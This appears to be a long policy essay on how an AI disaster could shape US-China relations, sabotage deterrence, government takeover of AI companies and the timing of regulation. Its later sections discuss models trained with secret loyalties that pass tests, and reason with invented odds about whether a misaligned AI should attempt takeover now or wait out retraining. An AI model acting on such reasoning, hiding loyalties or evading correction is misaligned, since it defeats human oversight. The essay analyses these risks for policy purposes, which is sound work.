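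The *Maine* is a better parallel for an attack by a state, or by a group working for it, because the public would demand retaliation. The government would put money into military AI and probably exempt it from whatever rules applied to civilian companies. Proxies make this worse because a government could be blamed for deaths it hadn't ordered. For example, it might have paid hackers to spy on a power grid without knowing that their AI agents could shut it down. I expect an attack to raise existential risk more than an accident with the same number of deaths. An attack could still lead to restraint if both governments were frightened by how close they came to war, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but they might not stop in time.

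A government's attempts to contain a runaway AI system could also look like an attack. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes escalating responses to a system that resists human control, from closer monitoring and isolating particular computers to shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. In the worst cases, governments would turn off power stations and accept terrible damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics aside but notes that a system could establish itself all over the world. Removing it would then require governments either to cooperate or to violate each other's sovereignty. If American officials disabled a Chinese data centre to destroy copies of an escaped American model, Beijing would correctly see this as sabotage but misjudge the motive.

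### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think that threats of such sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that a state about to gain superintelligence would endanger its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have little reason to bid for dominance.

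A rival could escalate from spying on the project to secretly corrupting its training, then to openly attacking its computers, and finally to bombing its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already more or less exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. To make it more stable, they recommend that states tell each other what these steps of escalation are, build data centres far from cities and develop ways to inspect projects without exposing their secrets.

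The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower will attack if the other can always destroy it in return. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned this comparison soon after the strategy appeared. A country relying on nuclear deterrence can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival finishes its AI project, since afterwards may be too late. This encourages countries to act early on weak evidence. A threat to bomb a rival's data centres also may not be believable, because the rival might retaliate with conventional or even nuclear weapons.

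It is also hard to tell when a project becomes a bid for dominance. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but the decisive step in AI might be a better training method that a few researchers keep on their own computers. Sabotage might only delay one training run while copies of the model survive elsewhere, and it would encourage governments to hide and scatter their data centres, making later sabotage harder. Defenders of MAIM can reply that states already hack each other and won't ignore a threat to their survival, so it is better to plan for sabotage than to be surprised by it. That is a fair argument for agreeing on limits, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage will deter anyone.

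A disaster could lead a government to carry out a threat to attack a rival's AI project. If an escaped Chinese system had killed thousands of people abroad, American officials might decide that its successor would be worse and attack the data centre training it. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that the real aim was to protect America's lead. Large training runs also sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a frightened government might mistake such a failure for sabotage and retaliate.

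The same disaster could instead make deterrence more stable. Both governments would have seen what they wanted to prevent, and each would find the other's threats more believable. They might agree on a clear limit, such as not letting an AI system design its successor without close human supervision. But deterrence also requires a promise not to attack a rival that stays within the limit, and a government can't easily make that promise if it can't tell whether the rival is complying. Limited sabotage might lower existential risk by delaying a reckless project, but it could also start a war between great powers, Ord's main example of something that raises existential risk.

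### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The September agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel is the most direct attempt so far to keep an AI accident from becoming this kind of conflict. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first exchange, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They met in New York on 20 September and also discussed trade, The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports. Both governments announced the result after that week's Washington summit.

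The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, apart from President Trump's preference for "super intelligence", or SI, over "artificial intelligence". Each describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. Before the summit, Bessent said that the two sides had discussed rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. But Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reports that the White House document didn't specify which incidents would count, which agencies would run the channel or how it would work.

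Huxiu suggests that the near boarding of the Chinese ship led to the channel, on the grounds that CNN published its story two days before the New York talks. Neither government has connected the two, and the dates alone are weak evidence. Huxiu also reports that the governments still disagreed about who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that export controls on chips were not on the agenda. Leaving chips out probably made an agreement easier, as leaving out underground tests did for the 1963 test ban treaty.

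In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's account of it was more specific than Xinhua's, which said Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which military actions the understanding covers and how much human involvement is enough.

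The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or when they would be negotiated. The announcement was still a change from September, when he said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. udn's report of that date describes preparations for the meeting but doesn't confirm that it took place.

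More ambitious agreements look unlikely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the current relationship allows. He adds that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. If Chan is right about Trump, a disaster that made the American lead look smaller could end the talks when they were most useful.

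### Whether the channel could settle blame

A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding if the other side can check the message. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate, and Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went. Chinese officials who found American AI agents in a hospital network would have no similar way to check whether anyone had ordered the intrusion.

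Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the intrusion is an attack. Washington calls to say it was an accident. It would make that call in 95% of real accidents, but also in 60% of attacks, because lying is easy. The call should therefore lower Beijing's estimate only to about 21%. Washington would be much more convincing if it also handed over the agents' logs and let Chinese engineers question the developer. Suppose it would do both in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, since the evidence might expose an attack. The table shows the result, and what would happen if months of hostility had already raised Beijing's suspicion to 80%.

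| | Chance of an attack, in Beijing's view | After a call | After a call with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistrust | 30% | 21% | 5% |
| Severe mistrust | 80% | 72% | 33% |

A communication channel between rival powers that carries only assurances would do little to settle blame, and even good evidence might not be enough when relations are bad. The other side may also refuse to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

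The channel would also need a rule for when to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning, since people can find an intruding agent before it does damage. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and would then need technical staff to handle the reports.

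Under existing laws, companies would often report incidents too late. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues propose that some events, including a developer's loss of control over its system, should be reported to other countries immediately, even if no one has been hurt. They took the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox.

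They also tried their criteria on ten incidents. AI-assisted spying by a state qualified for international escalation, and a case of an autonomous agent pursuing the wrong goal led to a lower-level alert. A case of military AI targeting was excluded at an early step because the criteria follow existing laws, which don't cover military uses. The 1986 nuclear notification convention has a similar gap, since it lets countries choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An incident channel that excluded military uses would not have covered the Chinese cargo ship.

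The American and Chinese militaries hold their own talks, which might fill part of this gap. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. An American officer could use those contacts to explain a mistaken boarding, but would probably have to disclose how the military uses AI.

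Civilian evidence is sensitive too. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well it protects such information. The logs that could prove that a disaster was an accident might also help Chinese engineers copy the model or find its weaknesses, and an American company may hold the only complete set. In a crisis, the US government might have only hours to persuade China, so it would need the power to take the logs without waiting for the company's consent.

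## Government takeover or merger of AI companies

A government that can take an AI company's logs in an emergency may decide it should also take the computers, the models or the whole company. People were calling for this before any disaster. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that it can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued the opposite, noting that every technological revolution eventually leads to calls for central control. If an AI system killed several thousand people, the public and politicians would be much more willing to consider Ackerman's argument.

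Nationalization means government ownership or direct control. Officials can control a company without owning it, which Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, called "soft nationalization" in 2024. They thought the US government was unlikely to take full ownership of the AI companies. They expected it to increase its control gradually, through rules, contracts and emergency powers, as the danger to national security became more obvious.

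### From embedded officials to public ownership

The table runs from the weakest form of control to the strongest.

| Form of control | What the government gains | Position in US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules and embedded officials | Early knowledge of new models, and a say in who works on them | Largely possible through contracts |
| Licences | A veto over training or release | Needs a new law |
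| Emergency orders | First claim on a company's services, or a temporary halt | Allows priority orders, but a general power to halt needs a new law |
| Forced merger of computing power | One project with far more chips than any company had | Untested |
| Public ownership | Profits, appointments and lasting control | Allows agreed purchases of shares, but seizure needs Congress |

After an AI model is stolen or escapes, the government could make background checks and guarded buildings a condition of its contracts, and station officials inside the companies. These officials would probably hear about a dangerous model sooner than any outside inspector, and would also hear about models that the military might want.

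Licences go further because a company would need permission before it acted. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb costs that start-ups can't. If he is right, licences could reduce the industry to a few developers even if no one ordered a merger.

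Public ownership could begin with the government taking small stakes in AI companies. In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Ordinary shares might bring in money without giving officials much influence. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threatened public safety. Because of that veto, a single golden share could affect existential risk more than a claim to a tenth of the company's profits.

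Seizing a company is much harder. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to do so without Congress.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 gives the president his broadest powers over AI companies. Congress passed it to let presidents direct private industry for national defence. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the government uses some of its powers routinely and has almost never used others.

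The government regularly uses the act to move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Under such an order, an AI company would have to serve the government before other customers, but with the same model. The president can also force a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials rationed copper and aluminium under this allocation power during the Korean War but have barely used it since. The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, in an order the government has since rescinded.

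The government has a weaker case when it asks for something the company doesn't sell. If it wants an existing model without the usual limits on use, it can argue that only the terms of sale have changed, and the company can reply that the limits are part of the product. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the act doesn't clearly let the president order one. Forcing the company to retrain a model might also violate its freedom of speech, but no court has settled that question.

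A forced merger of computing power might be easier to defend than forced retraining, because data centres are facilities and the act lets the president allocate facilities. But Rozenshtein notes that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording.

Congress also has to keep renewing most of the Defense Production Act. The act's main powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put an extension into a draft stopgap bill. In October, the administration was using the act to try to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). Each renewal gives Congress a chance to decide how the act applies to AI before a president has to guess in an emergency.

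### The threats against Anthropic and Nvidia

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Officials also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). By Friday they had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban, an approach that Lawfare found legally doubtful. Rozenshtein pointed out that it was contradictory to treat the same company as a security risk and as so essential that the government had to compel its help.

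In November the reported target was Nvidia, which designs many of the chips that AI developers use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on the 12th. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the act as leverage to make the board take him back. The supposed plan was to force Nvidia to shift production to military projects unless Huang returned. A Pentagon official said these conversations "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* adds that the act doesn't explicitly let the government appoint executives, and that the board reportedly didn't regard the talks as a threat. Trump openly said he had persuaded the board, which reinstated Huang on 23 November.

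The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence against the view that state control would make AI development more cautious, because the government wanted to remove the company's restrictions. It also shows that officials can use the act without winning in court, since a company may give in rather than risk losing. But both episodes happened under one administration and without a disaster. After a loss of control that killed Americans, the same officials might want stricter limits.

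The DPA could also help companies slow down. Section 708 of the act gives competitors some protection from antitrust law if they cooperate under an agreement that the president initiates. The attorney general must first find that national defence requires the agreement and that nothing less restrictive would do. Trump has authorized such cooperation on munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. Without waiting for Congress, a president could try the same route to get AI companies to pause together, or to get them to pool their chips and race China. Companies that agreed to pause might still need a law to bind any developer that refused to join.

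### Three versions of a government project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up couldn't protect such a technology from Chinese spies, and that no private chief executive should command it. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, without the government seizing their laboratories, and thought their relationship with it might resemble that of a large defence contractor. He thought the government's shift would be sudden, like the response to COVID-19 in early 2020, when governments hesitated for weeks and then closed much of the economy.

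Aschenbrenner thinks a government-led project could be safer because it would have a larger lead. A project well ahead of its rivals can spend months making its systems safe without being overtaken. This helps only if officials are willing to use up the lead, and the fear of China that persuaded them to start the project would also tempt them not to pause.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a government that does use its lead. In its "slowdown" ending, a committee of officials and company leaders restricts a model that seems to be working against its developer. The president then uses the DPA to transfer most of the computing power of the developer's American rivals to the developer, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. This lets the developer return to a safer and more transparent kind of model and still stay ahead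 of China. Humanity survives, but a small committee gains enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't recommend everything that happens in this ending.

The third version comes from Barnett and Scher, who prefer a worldwide halt. In their "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and gain control of its development everywhere. They compare this with "Light-Touch", in which private companies continue much as they do now.

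| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |

On these ratings, a takeover would keep the most capable systems away from terrorists, but it would make war and permanent tyranny more likely and leave a high risk of losing control. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgement of a project that races. A government could instead take over the companies and then stop, which would be closer to the halt they favour. They list this change of course as a subject for research, along with how a national project could recognize that its strategy had become too dangerous. A disaster might convince a government of the danger, but one that had just spent heavily on the project would be reluctant to change course.

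### One project or several

In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, compared a single Western AGI project with several. They concluded, without much confidence, that merging the projects would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power.

They were less sure how a merger would affect the AI race and security. It would end the competition among American companies, but China might respond by speeding up. A single project would have fewer points of entry to protect, and the government might protect them better than a company could. But it would also be a more attractive target for spies, and the government can help several companies protect their models without merging them.

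Separate AI projects don't serve as backups against loss of control. If one company builds a system that escapes and destroys civilization, it doesn't help that the other companies were careful. The common criticism that a merged project is a single point of failure is therefore partly misleading for this risk. Separate projects can serve as backups against a seizure of power, though, because a company outside the plot may have AI systems good enough to detect or resist it.

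Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five companies has an independent 4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one does so is then about 18.5%. The table adds a chance that someone uses AI to seize power permanently, and compares the five companies with two merged projects.

| | Loss of control | Permanent seizure of power | Either |
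|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 18.5% | 1% | 19.3% |
| One project that slows down | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| One project that races a foreign rival | 18% | 5% | 22.1% |

In this example, a merged project that slows down is safer than five separate companies, even though it is two and a half times as dangerous as any one of them and makes a seizure of power five times as likely. If the merged project races, it is no longer safer. The example somewhat overstates the case for a merger because companies use similar methods and are likely to make similar mistakes, so the real risk from five of them would be less than 18.5%.

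A government project would also be harder to criticize. If Jacob Coxon had worked on a classified project instead of at OpenAI and Anthropic, he might have risked prison by publishing his warning. In July 1945, about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless it had refused public surrender terms. The petition didn't reach him before the bombing, and the government kept it secret for years. In *AI 2027*, the slowdown follows a leak to the press. The security that Aschenbrenner wants for a national project might prevent such a leak as well as the theft of models.

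Secrecy lets a project discuss a dangerous weakness in its model without teaching criminals how to exploit it. Inspectors with security clearances could provide some criticism, but they would work for the government they were supposed to restrain, and the public could not check their findings.

### From control of AI to control of the state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the danger of a power grab. Today, anyone who wants to seize a country needs many people's help, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials could remove this obstacle. A head of state could have systems built to obey him personally. An insider could also train a secret loyalty into a model, which would then pass its tests and act only when the insider needed it. Even without such loyalty, a few people with sole access to the best systems might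 use them to plan a coup and build weapons that nobody else could match.

A forced merger makes sole access much more likely. It also means one model with a secret loyalty might run in the army, the police and the tax office at the same time. If there were several developers, the government could buy from more than one and use each company's models to check the others'.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about a period in which AI systems do most AI research and years of progress take months. Courts, rival companies and other branches of government can restrain someone only while that person can't vastly outthink them, and a project with a modest lead at the start of such a period might soon have a decisive one. The paper also notes that AI capabilities might spread quickly enough to preserve some of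 these checks. A merger would make this less likely, because fewer domestic developers would be left to spread those capabilities.

Forethought's proposed safeguards include rules against using AI to help with a coup, independent tests for secret loyalties, and access for more than one institution. A government project could adopt all of them. For example, it could give Congress and the courts their own access to the best models, so that the president's staff weren't the only people using them. These protections would be much easier to put in place before the takeover, while the companies and Congress could still bargain for them.

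### What a disaster changes

A planned takeover could take years to negotiate, but after a disaster the government might have only weeks. A frightened country can nationalize a service quickly and keep it nationalized. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress voted to replace the private contractors who screened airline passengers with federal employees. President Bush signed the law ten weeks after the attacks, and a federal agency still runs the screening a quarter of a century later.

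Some emergency takeovers end. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, while the United States was at war. Congress limited how long he could keep them, and their owners got them back in March 1920. A takeover of an AI company would be harder to reverse, because the government might return old models and empty data centres but keep the powerful system it had built in the meantime.

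Courts and legislatures may also be too slow. The Supreme Court acted remarkably fast to stop Truman's seizure of the steel mills, but it still took about two months. If AI were already speeding up AI research, the project could gain a lasting advantage in that time. Judges might also hesitate to overrule a president just after a deadly disaster, especially if the evidence was secret.

Congress could set limits in advance by amending the DPA. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Elizabeth Warren will chair the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for the act. In February she accused Trump and Hegseth of wanting to use the act "to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Trump could veto a bill that only reduced his powers, but he would find it harder to veto limits included in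 a renewal of the act if he needed it for fuel or munitions.

An emergency takeover would give control to whoever was in office, whatever their views on AI safety. In late 2026, the president had called the danger of AI taking over a hoax, and the defence secretary had threatened a company over its limits on military use. A later president might be far more cautious and still be dangerous with sole control of the best systems. Anyone who hopes for a takeover after a disaster therefore has to accept that a government they didn't vote for might carry it out.

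How officials used their new control would again depend on the cause of the disaster. They might stop AI development after an accident at a company, but turn the companies into weapons suppliers after an attack by a hostile state. If the military's own AI had killed people, the case for giving the rest of the industry to the military would look much weaker.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the power to halt development

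Trump's Super Intelligence Force could become the headquarters for a takeover, but so far it can only coordinate federal policy and give advice. Its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The attorney general must consult that chairman before approving an agreement under section 708 of the DPA. Vice President Vance is also a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force therefore already includes several of the people who would organize a merger, although nobody has shown that they plan one.

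The leader of the Super Intelligence Force, intelligence chief Jay Clayton, has rejected a pause and called superintelligence "a national security issue", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He believes existing laws can deal with harm from AI, and compares the government's task to promoting aviation and air safety together. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." A takeover run by the Force in its present form would probably resemble Aschenbrenner's project more than a halt. The Force must consult consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports, but they have no veto.

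The proposed Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary halt development, which is a narrower and probably safer power than a takeover or merger. Officials who could only stop a model couldn't use it against their opponents. The company would also remain separate and could challenge them in public.

A secretary could still use the power to halt a model to make the company meet other demands. For example, the secretary could offer to lift an order if the company gave the Pentagon a version of the model without restrictions, much as the government used the DPA to threaten Anthropic. The secretary could bargain again each time the order came up for renewal. The bill's limits on other officials apparently wouldn't stop a president from using the DPA to demand the model's services for national defence. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the secretary to publish the conditions for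 lifting an order, and by forbidding any condition that gave the government more access to the model than safety testing required.

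## How the timing of the disaster changes its effect

The timing of a disaster could matter as much as its cause. A disaster might prompt Congress to give officials the power to halt AI development, but that power would do little good if a company had already trained the system they needed to stop.

The accident in the intensive-care wards could happen 20 years before any AI system is able to threaten humanity, when the software in the wards is a program that does only one job. It could happen three years before that point, when the software is an early relative of the dangerous systems. Or it could happen when AI systems already do most of the work of designing their successors. The same number of patients die in each case, but people have very different amounts of time to respond.

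### Decades before the danger

Rob Bensinger thinks a disaster with a major effect would probably make things worse, but he could imagine an early one helping. In his scenario, narrow AI causes a huge accident 20 to 40 years before general AI would otherwise arrive. The main benefit is that a larger number of serious technical people feel able to discuss frightening outcomes from AI. The accident might also delay general AI by about five years.

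Bensinger's scenario depends on people not concluding that narrow systems like the one that failed are the real danger, and on AI researchers not turning against safety work. He didn't expect anything like it to happen, partly because he suspected that general AI was less than 20 years away. He also thought an early disaster was less likely than a late one, guessing a 6% chance of a very large AI disaster more than six years before general AI saved or destroyed the world and a 10% chance of one in the final six years.

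An early disaster would leave time to train people. A student who chose AI safety because of it could finish a doctorate and be running a laboratory by the time the dangerous systems arrived. After a late disaster, only people who already have the skills could move into safety work, though companies can move them quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time the company's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, and that it grew faster after the Hugging Face break-in.

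Public attention wouldn't last 20 years. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are confident of a quick solution. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and how many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Their interest then declines and moves to another issue. Downs thought this happened to problems that hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and were no longer exciting. The hospital deaths would fit this description well, because they would bereave a few thousand families, while a rich industry and its millions of customers would benefit from AI.

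Downs also noticed that the agencies and programmes governments create during the alarm tend to outlive it. The American drug law of 1962 has lasted more than 60 years, although few people who take a medicine today think about thalidomide. So fading attention is a smaller problem for an early disaster than it seems, if legislators pass a law before people lose interest.

But the law may not suit the systems that come later. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it based most obligations on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and the final act included duties for general-purpose models. Over 20 years the mismatch could be much worse. If hospital software had killed the patients in 2005, investigators would have looked for a faulty line of code, and Congress might have made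 programmers justify every line. Nobody could apply that rule to a modern AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote.

An agency that could rewrite its own rules would cope better. However, it would spend most of those 20 years on ordinary software, and companies would have the same 20 years to gain influence over it.

### How far AI advances while Congress writes a law

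A disaster three years before AI could cause an existential catastrophe would involve a system more relevant to that risk than an earlier disaster would, but lawmakers would have to act quickly. The Oil Pollution Act became law almost 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so 18 months is a reasonable guess for a major AI law. Regulators might need even longer to write the detailed rules.

AI could change a great deal in that time. The best-known measure of progress is the "time horizon" used by METR, the organization that helped to investigate the July break-in. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent should complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles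 four and a half times in 18 months:

Growth before the law applies = 2^(18/4) ≈ 23

If a model could do two days of an expert's work when the disaster happened, its successor would be able to do about nine weeks' work by the time the law applied.

The doubling time depends on which years the estimate covers. In January, METR (2026) gave 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. Chan and colleagues give about three months since 2024. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) still gave four months for the original chart and reported that some abilities continued to grow exponentially. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

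The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become before a law applied.

| Delay before the law applies | Doubling every 196 days | Every four months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| One year | 3.6 | 8 | 16 |
| 18 months | 7 | 23 | 64 |

The United States took ten weeks to pass its airport screening law after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the response to an AI disaster came that quickly, the doubling time would hardly matter, but over 18 months it makes a ninefold difference.

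Errors in METR's data probably matter less than the choice of years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the true doubling time is within 10% of four months, the growth over 18 months is between 17-fold and 32-fold.

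An AI system that can do tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as capable, let alone 23 times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are also much tidier than real work. He estimates that AI agents doing real work inside OpenAI reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, lawmakers have more time than the table implies.

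OpenAI's figures are less reassuring at lower success rates. From March to October, the share of research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. In both months, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, while seven months of progress raised it by more than 20. Very roughly, this means the length of task that agents could complete at a given success rate doubled twice, or once every three and a half months.

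The success rate that matters depends on the danger. A company needs reliable agents before it can hand its research over to them, but an agent trying to escape from a test may need to succeed only once.

### Would a dangerous system fail first?

People can learn from a loss-of-control disaster only if an AI system tries to take over and visibly fails before it is strong enough to succeed. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, doubted that this would happen. He thought the range of capability between a system too weak to do frightening damage and one too strong to fail at a takeover was narrow. A system in that range would probably realize that it could fail and wait until it was stronger.

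Kokotajlo had a high standard for a warning. It had to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismissed existential risk from AI. His example was an AI that tries to conquer the world and gets as far as taking over North Korea. Many smaller disasters would still kill thousands of people and lead to new laws.

Gradual progress doesn't fully answer his argument. If each model is only slightly better than the last, some model has to fall in the dangerous range, but it could go unnoticed. If developers trained the next model on its output, the next model might even inherit its goals.

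Whether such a system should wait depends on whether its developers would retrain or replace it in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt to take over has a 1% chance of success now, and that a much stronger version would have an 80% chance. If the system has a 50% chance of keeping its goals until then, waiting gives it a 40% chance of success. But developers often retrain and replace models. If it has only a 1% chance of keeping its goals, waiting gives it a 0.8% chance, and gambling now is slightly better. Kokotajlo put the chance that a system would gamble like this and get partway at about 5%.

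A system might also misjudge its chances, because AI abilities are very uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. So a system could be very good at breaking into networks but bad at predicting what people would do when they noticed. Someone replying to Kokotajlo imagined a system that tries to take over the world without realizing that unplugging its computer would stop it. Kokotajlo found this implausible, and the person who suggested it put the chance of anything similar at 2 to 10%.

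Another reply was that there would be many AI systems with different aims, most with no interest in taking over the world. Some would embezzle money or threaten their users, and military ones might desert. Kokotajlo accepted that a series of smaller failures like these was more likely than one big failure and could persuade people just as well. But developers would presumably correct the failures they could see, which might leave only the patient systems, so accidents could become less frequent even as the remaining danger grew.

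Misuse could cause a disaster before any AI system is able to take over the world, because terrorists have no reason to wait until then. Even if every dangerous AI system waited, people could still use weaker ones to kill thousands.

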